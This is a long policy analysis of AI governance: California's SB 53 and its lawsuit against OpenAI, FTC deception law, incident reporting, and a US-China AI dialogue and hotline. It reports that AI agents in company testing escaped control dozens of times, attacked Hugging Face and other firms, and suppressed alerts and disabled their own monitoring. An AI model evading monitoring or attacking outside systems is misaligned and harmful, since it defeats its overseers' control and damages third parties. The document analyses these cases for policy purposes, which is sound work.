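Self-policing needs some outside pressure. Andrew King, who co-wrote the first Responsible Care study, reaches a similar conclusion in Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*. He finds that effective programs have a government or campaign group that can threaten the members, impartial checks on compliance, and a way to revise the rules. INPO had all of these, and its members also shared the cost of accidents. The early Responsible Care program had little beyond meetings and embarrassment. The White House Accord adds outside audits but no threat to back them up. Confidential reporting works differently because people have to trust that their reports won't be used against them, but even in aviation it operates alongside a regulator with full powers to investigate and punish.

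Five of the seven arrangements followed a disaster. The Montreal Protocol did not, but it was helped by good substitutes for ozone-depleting chemicals and by the alarming discovery of the ozone hole over Antarctica. The Biological Weapons Convention did not either, and states could agree on it quickly partly because it had no inspectors. Frontier AI has no good substitute, so governments that want a demanding agreement before the first AI crisis have no precedent among these cases.

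## Can domestic law make voluntary commitments enforceable?

Self-policing has worked best in industries where outsiders could punish companies for breaking their commitments. Domestic law can supply that pressure without waiting for a treaty. Legislators can require companies to publish safety policies and follow them, regulators can treat a broken public promise as deception, and governments can close their markets to companies that don't meet safety conditions. California, New York, Illinois and the EU have already turned some voluntary practices into legal duties. But these laws deal better with the release of models than with tests inside a company, such as the one in which the attack on Hugging Face began.

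### Laws that hold companies to their own policies

California's SB 53 requires large AI developers to publish and follow a safety framework and to report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services. It also prohibits materially false or misleading statements about how a developer manages catastrophic risk. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Newsom signs AI transparency bill prioritizing safety* (2025), the law protects employees who report violations, and from 2027 the office will publish yearly summaries of incidents without naming the companies.

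Illinois (SB 315) and New York (the RAISE Act) have similar laws, according to CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026). The EU AI Act covers more models and allows much larger fines.

| | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act | EU AI Act and its code of practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who has the main duties | Developers with revenue above $500 million and a model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations | Much the same | Anyone offering a model with "systemic risk" in the EU, presumed above 10²⁵ operations |
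| Deadline for reporting an incident | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
| Outside audit | Not required | Not required | Outside evaluators test the model, with exceptions |
| Largest fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | 3 percent of worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher |
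| Start | January 2026 | January 2027 | Duties in August 2025, fines from August 2026 |

For a company with $40 billion in annual revenue, the EU's maximum fine is $1.2 billion. California's $1 million fine equals about 13 minutes of that company's revenue. A fine that small wouldn't make anyone delay a valuable model, though it can still hurt a company's reputation.

Signing the EU's code of practice is voluntary, but the duties in the AI Act apply either way, and a company that doesn't sign has to show the European Commission in some other way that it complies. Meta refused to sign, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Summit pledges, by contrast, impose no legal duties on companies that abandon them.

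A law that requires a company to follow its own safety policy is only as clear as that policy. In February 2026 the Midas Project claimed that OpenAI had violated SB 53 by releasing its GPT-5.3-Codex model without safeguards that OpenAI's framework required. OpenAI replied that the wording was ambiguous and that the extra safeguards applied only to models capable of long-range autonomy. Fortune (2026) reports that the company had no definitive way to measure such autonomy and relied on tests it considered reasonable proxies. The Midas Project answered that OpenAI therefore couldn't prove that the model lacked it. Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the advocacy group Encode, said the documents didn't look ambiguous to him. A prosecutor who brought such a case would have to persuade a judge that the company had misinterpreted its own policy.

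Legal enforcement can also lead companies to promise less. In the invented example of a company-government arrangement, the parties had a 0.5 chance of keeping it, and the overall chance of preventing a crisis was 0.081. A law that raised the chance of compliance to 0.8 would raise the overall chance to about 0.13 if the promises stayed the same. But if companies weakened their promises, and the chance that a kept promise works fell from 0.3 to below about 0.19, the overall chance would be lower than it was without the law.

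### The incidents that SB 53 missed

SB 53 sets a high threshold for reporting. CalMatters explains that the law treats a risk as catastrophic if it could kill at least 50 people, involve a chemical or biological weapon, or cause losses above $1 billion. Most other events become reportable only if somebody dies or is injured. The attack on Hugging Face therefore triggered no duty to report (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*), and OpenAI disclosed it voluntarily.

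In August OpenAI, which had once opposed SB 53, asked California to extend it to models still in training or evaluation. Developers would have to monitor these models for conduct that "could bypass a third party's security controls" and compromise that party's confidential information. This would cover the attack on Hugging Face, but apparently not an agent that sent the police a false tip or one that switched off its own company's monitoring. The second case is plausible. *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (Associated Press, 2026) reports that the state's lawyers cite OpenAI's own October disclosure that agents inside the company could suppress alerts and disable monitoring.

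Governor Gavin Newsom went further in September, ordering state agencies to recommend, by 16 November, how to require outside evaluators at AI companies, independent verification of their frameworks, a "kill switch" for emergencies, and reports on a wider range of loss-of-control incidents. In 2024 he had vetoed SB 1047, a bill with audits and a kill switch, so the incidents of 2026 seem to have changed his position considerably. But his order only asks for recommendations, so it doesn't change any company's duties.

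Newsom has also signed two laws on auditing. CBS News' *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments* explains that SB 813 creates a framework for checking whether AI systems comply with state law, while AB 1405 creates a registry of auditors with standards for their independence, which the White House Accord lacks. The two laws seem mainly to establish who qualifies as an auditor, so California may still need to require frontier developers to hire one and fix the problems the audit finds.

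### California's suit against OpenAI

California sued OpenAI in San Francisco Superior Court on 16 November 2026. CNA's *California sues OpenAI over AI models’ cyberattacks on Hugging Face, other companies* describes it as the first suit by a state over the cyberattacks. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites two older laws in its caption. The Unfair Competition Law prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. Section 3494 of the Civil Code lets public bodies act against a public nuisance, which is something that harms a community or a considerable number of people. The caption doesn't cite SB 53, but the Unfair Competition Law allows the state to rely on violations of other laws.

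The state alleges that OpenAI:

- knowingly tested dangerous models in a flawed environment, without safeguards that it builds into its public models
- assured the public that these tests ran under strict control and constant oversight, while failing to follow its own internal policies
- ignored or missed signs, in the weeks before the July attack, that its agents had escaped
- answered subpoenas with blog posts, public information and redacted copies of a few dozen communications

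The state makes these allegations on "information and belief", meaning it believes they are true but still has to prove them. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* notes that no court has ruled on whether OpenAI broke the law or created a nuisance.

In its complaint, the state says OpenAI admitted to the Attorney General's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. IBTimes UK explains that OpenAI reported these cases itself and that they aren't 80 separately confirmed cyberattacks, although Attorney General Rob Bonta might have given that impression by calling the Hugging Face attack "only one of 80 known incidents". Some of the cases may have been minor.

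Even so, the public seems to have known about only a minority of them. NPR's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026) reports the state's claim that there were more than OpenAI had disclosed or outside researchers had found. Focal News' *California Sues OpenAI, Alleging 80+ Agent Escapes* (2026), a less established source, says OpenAI's public log lists 28 incidents. If both counts use the same definition, OpenAI had published about a third of them.

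OpenAI's spokesman, Drew Pusateri, said the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem that every major AI lab has identified. He said the company had published detailed technical and independent reports, strengthened its safeguards and created a framework for identifying misaligned behaviour, and would continue to work with the Attorney General. Pointing to rivals' similar trouble is a weak answer to the claim that OpenAI misled people, but it may help more when a judge decides what precautions were reasonable.

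The state wants court orders, the return of any money or property that OpenAI acquired through unfair competition, the surrender of any profits from the alleged misconduct, and penalties of $2,500 per violation against each of the two named defendants, the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group. If a court counted 80 incidents as 80 violations by each defendant, the penalties would total only $400,000 (80 × 2 × $2,500). But courts can count many more violations in cases about misleading statements. In California's case over Johnson & Johnson's pelvic mesh implants, the courts counted individual brochures and other communications as violations, and the penalty came to $302 million.

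An injunction would matter more than the money. A judge could order OpenAI to monitor its tests in a particular way and punish disobedience as contempt of court, which would make OpenAI's assurances enforceable. But this could take years. Santa Clara County filed its nuisance suit against lead paint makers in 2000, and the case wasn't settled until 2019. A preliminary injunction would come much sooner if the state asked for one and a judge agreed.

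Some campaigners want the courts to do far more. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), filed four days earlier with Public Citizen and two other groups, accuses Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX of violating the same law. The groups are asking the court to halt further development, according to LAist's *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* (2026). Unlike the Attorney General, private plaintiffs can sue under this law only if they have lost money or property themselves. A judge would probably also hesitate to stop an entire industry under a general law on business practices.

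### Broken promises as deception

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act nationwide against companies that deceive consumers. A claim is deceptive if it is likely to mislead consumers acting reasonably and if it matters to their decisions. The FTC doesn't have to prove that the company meant to lie.

Privacy policies acquired legal force this way. Most American companies didn't have to publish one in the 1990s, but the FTC began to treat violations of published policies as deception. The commission usually can't fine a company for a first offence, so it negotiates a consent order, often lasting 20 years, in which the company agrees to change its practices and accept regular outside assessments. If the company violates the order, the penalties can be very large. Facebook accepted such an order in 2012, after the FTC accused it of breaking privacy promises, and agreed in 2019 to pay $5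 billion for violating it.

A similar order against an AI company could require it to monitor its agents as it had promised and to let outsiders verify that it did. That would be more useful than most fines. But Facebook's $5 billion penalty came seven years after the order, and frontier companies replace their models within months.

Deception law works best on statements of fact, such as "We monitor every agent during testing," which are either true or false. A regulator could disprove very little in the White House Accord's statements of belief. Companies can protect themselves by making vaguer claims, just as they can under SB 53 by weakening their frameworks.

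The people who rely on a safety promise can also differ from the people it protects. Florida's June 2026 suit concerns ChatGPT users, who may have believed what OpenAI told them and been harmed as a result. PPC Land (2026) reports that the state is suing Sam Altman personally as well as the company, and is seeking up to $10,000 per violation of its deceptive practices law. Hugging Face, by contrast, was the victim of an attack that did not depend on its having read OpenAI's promises. To bring a case over that attack, a regulator would have to argue that OpenAI's customers would have cared how the company tested unreleased models, or use its separate power over unfair practices, which requires substantial harm to consumers.

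In September 2026 an FTC official confirmed an industry-wide inquiry covering Anthropic, OpenAI and other developers. The commission can demand documents in an inquiry and then close it without accusing anyone. Outsiders can ask the commission to act but can't force it to. The privacy group EPIC's *Complaint and Request for Investigation, Injunction, and Other Relief* (2024) had already contrasted OpenAI's talk of "safe and beneficial" AI with the opacity of its models. President Trump removed the commission's two Democratic members in 2025, so its willingness to act also depends on the administration. State attorneys general enforce similar laws and don't answer to the president, which makes them a useful backup.

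### The White House demand for incident reports

On 9 October 2026, President Trump's new AI task force said that developers must report security incidents involving their models, according to Reuters (2026). The White House called notification "not optional" but stated no penalty for staying silent. The requirement therefore falls somewhere between a voluntary commitment and a legal duty. A president can't normally create a new duty for private companies just by announcing it. He needs a law that gives him the power, or some other way to pressure them.

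The administration has other ways to pressure companies. It buys AI services, and in June it used export controls to take Anthropic's best model off the market for 18 days. Most large American developers would therefore probably report an incident they expected officials to discover anyway, but they have less reason to report one that nobody else knows about. If the government doesn't define what counts as an incident and set a reporting deadline, a company can also wait for weeks and still claim to have complied. CNA notes that AI companies have often disclosed breakouts weeks or months after they happened, and sometimes only after independent researchers had found them.

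California's suit against OpenAI shows why other companies might prefer not to report incidents. OpenAI told the state about its roughly 80 losses of control, and the state now uses that number as one of its main points against the company. The state also drew on OpenAI's public disclosures.

One remedy is to limit the liability of companies that report incidents. Aviation does something similar for pilots who report their own mistakes, but those mistakes also endanger the pilots, while an AI company that saves money on monitoring mostly puts other people's computers at risk. If reporting removed all liability, a company could test carelessly, report the damage and leave the victims to pay for it. It would also lose one of its main reasons to prevent incidents.

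A narrower protection could cover only the report itself. Under a law Congress passed in 2022 on reporting cyberattacks against critical infrastructure, courts can't accept a company's report as evidence against it, but victims can still sue over the attack if they can prove their case with other evidence. An AI law could do the same for reports that arrive within, say, 72 hours, and exclude companies that had ignored earlier warnings. This would reduce accountability a little but inform the government much sooner, which seems worthwhile because a government can't help contain an incident it hasn't heard about. Regulators would still need inspections or subpoenas, since a company that thinks nobody will ever find out gains little from protection.

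Congress would have to be involved, because a president can restrain federal agencies but can't cancel claims under California law. CNA reports that some members of Congress are already proposing mandatory security audits for the most powerful models. Such a bill could also protect the reports companies make, giving them a reason to be candid while auditors check whether they are.

### Would companies leave a market that demanded safety tests?

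Gordon LaForge and Robert C. Orr want middle powers to make access to their combined markets conditional on safety. They also propose shared testing facilities and a common system for monitoring incidents, according to PYMNTS. They want these countries to come to the Geneva AI summit in June 2027 with a joint agenda and clear limits on frontier development.

Companies have reacted to such demands in different ways. In March 2023, Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' personal data. OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in Italy, then restored it about four weeks later with an age check and better privacy information. Later that year, Canada passed a law to make large platforms pay for news. Google agreed to pay 100 million Canadian dollars a year, but Meta removed news from Facebook and Instagram in Canada. News was a small part of Meta's business, so removing it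 cost the company little.

The numbers in this example are invented, but they illustrate what a company would weigh up. Suppose a new model brings in an extra $5 billion a month worldwide for six months, until a successor replaces it, and a fifth of that comes from the middle powers.

| The company's choice | Revenue lost |
|---|---|
| Withhold the model from the middle powers | $6 billion |
| Delay it by a month in those countries only | $1 billion |
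| Delay it by a month worldwide | $5 billion |

The company would accept a month of testing before a release in those countries. It would also accept a worldwide delay of up to 1.2 months. Withholding the model from a single country with 2 percent of the revenue would cost $0.6 billion, so a company might tolerate a local delay but would not delay its worldwide release for that country. The middle powers therefore have much more influence together than separately. Competition also helps them, because a company that leaves loses its customers there to any rival that stays.

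The most likely result is a local delay, which wouldn't prevent much. If a model is dangerous because it can attack computers over the internet, Brazilians and Italians aren't safe from it just because they can't buy it yet. The middle powers would have to demand tests before the company releases the model anywhere or uses it internally, and those demands burden the company far more than a local delay.

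Washington might also intervene. Canada dropped its digital services tax in June 2025 after President Trump broke off trade talks over it. A coalition that included the EU, India and Japan would be harder to pressure, but its members depend on the United States for different things, and Washington could offer each a separate deal. The members would also need to agree on what to do if American companies withdrew and Chinese ones offered cheap open-weight models.

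### What domestic law can't reach

The most obvious gap in American law is its limited reach over Chinese developers. A state can fine a foreign company that does business there, but it has little power over one with no local office or assets. Compute thresholds leave further gaps. DeepSeek-R1's training run used less than half the compute of the EU's threshold and one twenty-fifth of California's. The European Commission can designate a smaller model as a systemic risk, but only after someone recognizes the danger.

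Even domestic law has a gap for models that companies keep for their own use. The EU AI Act excludes research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, and it may not apply at all to a model that its developer never sells. SB 53 does better by requiring large developers to address catastrophic risks from internal use in their frameworks and to send the state regular summaries of their assessments. But the companies write these summaries themselves, and state inspectors cannot enter their premises to check them.

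State laws are also vulnerable to federal action and company lawsuits. In December 2025 President Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws, and Congress could override them. xAI has challenged another California law, which requires developers to disclose what is in their training data. According to Law360's *Calif. Tells 9th Circ. AI Disclosure Law Helps Consumers*, a district court declined to suspend that law, and California has asked the appeals court to uphold the decision. If xAI wins, other companies could try similar arguments against the duty to publish a safety framework.

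## Could an agreement between the United States and China hold?

American laws and pledges hardly reach Chinese developers, which also weakens restraint in the United States. An official who wants an American company to hold a model back has to consider what Chinese companies will do. MIRI's researchers estimated that the nearest one would catch up about six months into an American pause. In June, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that America's "biggest risk" on AI was China getting ahead, according to *America’s ‘biggest risk’ on AI is China getting ahead, Bessent says* (Seth, 2026). In September, Trump said he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

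If Beijing accepted the same limits and kept to them, this objection would mostly disappear. Anthropic and OpenAI have said they would want Chinese companies to stop at the same time. But each government would need some reason to think the other wasn't cheating.

### When cheating pays

A simple game shows how much inspection such an agreement would need. Suppose both governments promise to keep their developers below some limit. The scores here are invented and represent how good each outcome is for a government. If both keep the promise, each gets 3. A government that cheats without being caught gets 5, because its companies pull ahead. A government caught cheating gets 0, because the other side starts racing too and perhaps adds sanctions.

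Let p be the chance of detection. Cheating is then worth, on average,

5 × (1 − p) + 0 × p = 5 × (1 − p)

Keeping the promise is worth 3. Cheating is worth 5 if it goes undetected and 0 if it is caught, so its average value is 5 × (1 − p), where p is the chance of being caught. Cheating is the better choice only if p is below 0.4. Inspectors who would catch a cheater half the time are enough to deter cheating, because its average value is then only 2.5.

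The 40 percent threshold depends heavily on the payoffs. When D is less than R, the threshold is (T − R) ÷ (T − D), where T is the payoff from undetected cheating, R the payoff from mutual restraint and D the payoff from detected cheating.

| Situation | T | R | D | Detection needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The original example | 5 | 3 | 0 | 40% |
| Winning the race is worth far more | 30 | 3 | 0 | 90% |
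| A caught cheater keeps part of its lead | 5 | 3 | 2 | 67% |
| Both prefer mutual restraint to winning | 2 | 3 | 0 | None |

The third row is a serious problem for AI, because inspectors might discover a violation only after the model existed. If a country caught cheating still ended up with more than 3, even certain detection would not deter it.

In the last row, each government would rather have both hold back than win, perhaps because it expects that nobody could control the winning system. Neither then gains by cheating on a rival that keeps its promise, even with no inspectors. But a government might still race because it fears that the other one will. Suppose it gets 3 if both hold back, 2 if only it races, 1 if both race, and 0 if only the other races. If q is the chance that the other side holds back, then holding back is worth 3q on average, and racing is worth 2q + (1 − q), or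 1 + q. Holding back is better only if q is above one half, so two governments that both want restraint will race if each thinks the other probably will. Inspectors could help by reassuring each government that the other is holding back.

### Which game are they playing?

The most important dispute is whether winning the race to build superintelligence (SI) is better than mutual restraint. Trump seems to think it is. Global Times' *Trump speaks highly of China visit, signaling continued positive momentum in ties* (2026) quotes him as saying on 20 November, "Whoever wins SI wins." Advocates of a ban think a superintelligent system would endanger the country that built it. Some people in the industry partly share that worry. Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, wrote in November that it is "hard to imagine" humanity keeping control of a system a thousand times smarter than people, according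 to VOA, the US government's international broadcaster.

Both could be right about different systems. A model that is somewhat better at planning cyberattacks gives its owner an advantage, while a much more capable one might be dangerous to everybody. Nobody knows how capable a model must be to pose that shared danger, so a government could keep competing for an advantage after models had passed that point.

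The model also treats each country as one player, but companies do most of the racing, and one could break a limit without telling its government. It also assumes that both countries are in the same position, although the United States is ahead. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, suggests in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* that this lead makes talks easier, because Trump's confidence in it gives him "more leeway" to approve them. But the lead could make limits harder to agree on, since a freeze would keep China in second place.

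It's also unclear how hard China is racing towards superintelligence. The Chinese government's "AI Plus" plan of August 2025 is mainly about spreading AI through the economy. If Beijing cares more about that than about building superintelligence, it may be less tempted to cheat on a limit for the most capable models than Washington thinks. But Washington acts on what it believes about China, and American racing could persuade Beijing to race as well.

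### What the two governments have agreed

The talks grew out of Trump's visit to Beijing in May 2026. After the visit, the Chinese foreign ministry announced that the two governments would hold a formal dialogue on AI, according to the South China Morning Post (2026). The more specific agreement came when Xi Jinping visited Washington in September. The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026) quotes the American wording from a White House fact sheet, and *Urgent* (2026), a bulletin from China's state news agency, Xinhua, gives the Chinese wording.

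| | White House | Chinese government |
|---|---|---|
| Dialogue | A "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", to "exchange views on risks and benefits" | A dialogue on AI, to "exchange views on AI-related risks and benefits" |
| Next round | "By November 2026" | In November |
| Incidents | A "bilateral communication channel for SI incidents" | "A communication channel for AI-related incidents" |

The two accounts are unusually close, except about what to call the technology. The White House said the leaders had agreed on the term "super intelligence". The Chinese foreign ministry said only that it "respects the US side's wording", according to Mint's *US-China AI hotline?*. The difference probably doesn't matter now, because the White House uses the term for all AI. It could matter later if a lawyer argued that an incident caused by an ordinary model didn't involve "super intelligence".

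Neither text limits what anyone may build. According to AFP's *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026), Trump wrote before the summit that he wanted to leave the technology "exactly where it is" and that China's position was the same. Xi, by contrast, spoke about keeping AI under human control.

Chinese officials have since asked for broader, global governance of AI. Foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun said that the United Nations should be the main channel for it, according to Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026). In October, Wang Yi, China's top diplomat, called for "globally-applicable rules and standards", as quoted in Xinhua's *China's top diplomat calls for China-US joint efforts on AI development, governance* (2026). Trump would find such rules difficult to accept, since he told other leaders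 in Shenzhen that the United States opposes "any form of globalist regulation". China also gives up little by proposing rules that it expects Washington to refuse.

Trade officials run the dialogue. Vice Premier He Lifeng and Bessent set it up under the trade talks they already lead and held a first session in September, according to China's commerce ministry, cited in Global Times' *China, US agree to convene the next AI dialogue*. The arrangement helps in some ways because the two men meet often and can reach their presidents. But the AI talks could also suffer whenever trade relations do, and the trade truce runs only until 10 January 2027.

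### The meeting in Shenzhen

Expectations for November were fairly concrete. Bessent said on 10 November that the two sides would exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release and had agreed on a direct channel for alerting each other to serious incidents. He had earlier mentioned possible protocols for uncontrollable agents and for keeping cyber and biological weapons from non-state groups, according to Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance*.

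Trump and Xi met on 19 November. China's account of the meeting, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), has one sentence on AI. Xi said the two countries should strengthen communication and coordination to guard against safety risks and ensure that AI "always remains under human control". The account doesn't mention the incident channel or any exchange of testing methods. The White House hadn't released its own account when CNA published *Warm embrace, fragile truce* shortly after the meeting.

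Trump said that he and Xi both favoured at least minimal safeguards. When a reporter asked what minimal meant, he replied that they hadn't discussed definitions, according to the Czech news site iDNES.cz. He and Xi expect to meet again in December at the G20 summit in Miami.

On 20 November Bessent told CNBC that the two presidents had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI. This was the most striking result of the trip, but it appeared in no official text. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* quotes him as saying first that humans should be involved in "any military decisions", then that AI shouldn't act autonomously in "major military actions". A drone that selects and attacks one vehicle would violate the first rule but probably not the second.

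The following week, VOA confirmed that no written statement from the talks included the understanding. On 28 November, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) noted that neither side had explained how the understanding would work. By contrast, when President Biden and Xi agreed in November 2024 that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons, both governments put the agreement in writing. Bessent's version covers many more decisions but is much easier for either side to deny.

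Even a written rule might change little in practice. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, another Washington think tank, told VOA that China's armed forces want AI to help them decide faster than their opponents. He warned that without clear limits, commanders under wartime pressure could come to rely on a machine's recommendations. An officer with ten seconds to approve a strike is technically involved in the decision, but foreign inspectors couldn't easily tell how much thought he had given it, or whether there was an officer at all. The main reason to expect compliance is that neither government wants its own machines to start a war. This may be a fairly good reason to expect it for the largest decisions.

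### An unfinished hotline

The incident channel has similar gaps. In September, Berkowitz (2026) pointed out in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that nobody had explained which incidents would justify using the channel or what each side would have to tell the other. Stephen Wu, an investor, asked whether an incident meant a stolen model, an AI-enabled intrusion or a market crash, and "who sits at each end". These questions still had no public answers after Shenzhen.

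A narrow definition would miss early warnings, while a broad one could lead to so many calls that officials stop taking them seriously. Who answers the calls matters just as much. Bessent and He can commit their governments to a tariff cut, but someone in Beijing who learns at night that American agents may be inside a power company's network needs to reach an engineer who can help shut them out.

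China's defence ministry also declined a call from the US defence secretary in February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon. The two governments agreed in September to speed up work on military crisis communications too, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). A technical office with a duty to answer would probably be more dependable than a line between political leaders, who may refuse a call to show anger.

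### The Incidents at Sea Agreement

The United States and the Soviet Union solved a comparable problem. Their warships had shadowed each other at close range for years, and in May 1967 the American destroyer *Walker* collided with Soviet warships on two consecutive days in the Sea of Japan. Either collision could have led someone to open fire. On 25 May 1972, during President Nixon's visit to Moscow, the two governments signed an agreement to prevent such incidents.

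The 1972 Incidents at Sea Agreement between the United States and the Soviet Union set rules for how captains behaved. They had to keep clear of the other side's formations, signal their intentions, and not simulate attacks by aiming guns or missiles at the other side's ships. Each side also had to give notice of dangerous exercises. When something went wrong, the navies exchanged information through their attachés, and they met every year to discuss the incidents. The agreement did not limit how many ships either navy could have, what weapons they carried, or where on the high seas they sailed.

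The agreement stayed in use after relations worsened in the late 1970s. In 1985 the US Navy Secretary, John Lehman, said incidents were much less frequent than in the 1960s and early 1970s. Some of the improvement may have come from better relations in the first years. The agreement failed to prevent a clash in 1988, when Soviet ships deliberately bumped two American warships in the Black Sea because the governments disagreed about the right to sail through territorial waters.

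The agreement worked mainly because neither navy had much to gain from a collision. In terms of the game, undetected cheating offered little benefit and was almost impossible because the victim was there to see it. The captains were also professionals with similar training, who could discuss a near miss without arguing about the rest of the Cold War.

An AI version might translate some of the rules. The middle column here is illustrative, and neither government has proposed these rules.

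| Rule for ships | Possible rule for AI | What makes it harder |
|---|---|---|
| Don't simulate attacks on the other side's ships | Don't test hacking agents on systems with internet access | Companies run the tests in private |
| Signal what the ship is about to do | Give agents a mark that identifies their developer | An agent or a hostile user could remove the mark |
| Warn of dangerous exercises, normally 3 to 5 days ahead | Warn at once if agents may have entered the other country's systems | The developer may not know yet |
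| Review incidents every year | Review incidents within days | The details expose weaknesses on both sides |

The biggest difference is that an AI incident is harder to attribute than a near-collision at sea. A captain could see which navy had nearly hit him, but an AI agent can work through rented servers in several countries. Christopher LaRoche, a researcher, calls the hotline a step in the right direction but asks how, if agents got into sensitive infrastructure, either government would assure the other that a deliberate attack wasn't under way.

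A phone call alone may not be very reassuring, because a government that had attacked on purpose could also blame a runaway agent. Suppose that, of 100 serious intrusions, 10 are accidents and 90 are deliberate. The country responsible calls to explain 8 of the accidents, but makes the same excuse for 18 of the deliberate attacks. Only 8 of the 26 calls, or 31 percent, are honest. If callers also had to hand over technical details that let the victim find and block the agents, deliberate attackers would seldom want to call. If only 2 of them did, and all 8 honest callers still did, 8 of 10 calls would be honest. These numbers are invented, but they suggest that what a country must share when it calls is more important than how quickly it calls.

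Another difference is the role of private companies. A navy can order its captains to follow a rule and punish those who don't, but Washington depends on companies to report AI incidents. It could honestly tell Beijing that it knew nothing about an intrusion, then have to correct itself a month later.

The speed of AI agents makes this worse. Two ships on a collision course may have several minutes to react, and their captains can see each other. Agents can copy files from many computers in that time. The two governments would have to agree in advance on the technical contacts, the form of the message and what each side will refrain from doing while it checks. Liao similarly wants specialists to work out in advance concrete scenarios in which AI errors start or escalate a war.

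The record of such agreements between the United States and China is less encouraging. The two governments signed a maritime consultation agreement in 1998 that set up meetings but contained few rules of behaviour. In 2001 a Chinese fighter and an American surveillance plane collided near Hainan, killing the Chinese pilot, and China held the American crew for 11 days. The governments added rules for encounters at sea and in the air in 2014 and 2015. China cancelled the maritime meetings after the Speaker of the US House of Representatives visited Taiwan in 2022, so the talks stopped when tension was high and they would have been most useful.

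### Do chip controls help or hurt?

The United States restricts exports of advanced AI chips to China. On 16 November the Commerce Department acted to stop Chinese companies from renting advanced American chips in other countries' data centres, with a rule that took effect on the day Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen. CNA reports that the rule requires licences for shipments to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, but exempts companies based in the United States. China's commerce ministry threatened countermeasures.

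The controls could make an agreement easier in some ways. A larger American lead would let Washington slow its own companies for longer before China caught up. China would also have fewer advanced chips to cheat with. And the United States could offer China better chips in return for restraint. Bessent says the most advanced Nvidia chip China can buy under licence is the H200, which he calls second-tier. Trump has suggested selling the better Blackwell chips in two or three years.

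But the same controls reduce what China gains from keeping an agreement. Suppose the controls lower China's payoff from undetected cheating from 5 to 4. If mutual restraint is still worth 3 to China, the detection threshold falls from 40 to 25 percent. If a freeze would leave China permanently behind, however, restraint might be worth only 1, and the threshold would rise to 75 percent. The United States could lower the threshold again by relaxing some controls on chips that inspectors can monitor.

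The controls may also make verification harder over time. Bessent noted that China has ordered few H200s because it is trying to build its own chips, though he thinks it is probably many years behind. Trump concedes that China will develop its own if the United States refuses to sell. Inspectors could count chips from Chinese factories only with Beijing's help. Smuggled chips are even harder to count, because their owners already have a reason to hide them.

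The greater short-term danger is that a dispute over chips stops the talks. After Washington extended export restrictions to subsidiaries of blacklisted companies in September 2025, China answered with sweeping controls on rare earths, and both sides then shelved the measures under the truce. The MATCH Act, a bill in Congress that would restrict sales of chip-making equipment, could be a "pretty big red line" for China, according to Chim Lee of the Economist Intelligence Unit. The Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November, and William Yang of the International Crisis Group says in The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* that he expects them to push for stricter controls.

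Guo Shan, an economist at Hutong Research, thinks a scandal over Nvidia chips allegedly diverted to China has probably reduced the chance of AI safety talks, because Beijing sees American officials fighting each other and doesn't know whom to talk to. Other analysts expected little effect on the Shenzhen meeting, and Trump and Xi did discuss AI there. But Bessent, who leads the AI dialogue, had just complained publicly about the Commerce Department's delays in restricting Nvidia exports. Chinese officials must find it hard to know whether a promise from him would bind the rest of the administration.

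### Is a narrow agreement worth having?

Chan expects only narrow steps for now. He calls a grand bargain or an arms control treaty for AI "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future". This seems right as long as the American president thinks he is winning and sees new rules as a threat to his lead.

People who want limits on development could reply that a hotline doesn't address the main danger, which is that a company loses control of a system nobody can stop. Representative Yassamin Ansari, a Democrat, wants Congress to pause advanced AI development and ban superintelligence, and says it "can't wait until 2027". The dialogue could also become an excuse for delay. Kuo Yu-jen, a Taiwanese scholar of Chinese politics, says in Daily Sabah's *Trump hails Xi summit as China quietly gains the upper hand* that this year's meetings served Xi's aim "to keep dragging things out and keep talking".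 He was speaking of relations in general, but the same tactic would work for AI, and an American administration that dislikes regulation could use it too.

This criticism is persuasive about loss of control but less so about escalation between governments, which a working communication channel might prevent even without an agreement to limit training.

Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) argue in *Before the first AI crisis* that the United States and China need to make a habit of talking before the first emergency. Scholars at Fudan University in Shanghai (2026) also see promising long-term prospects for cooperation on AI. The hope is that officials who have handled small incidents together will trust each other enough to negotiate limits.

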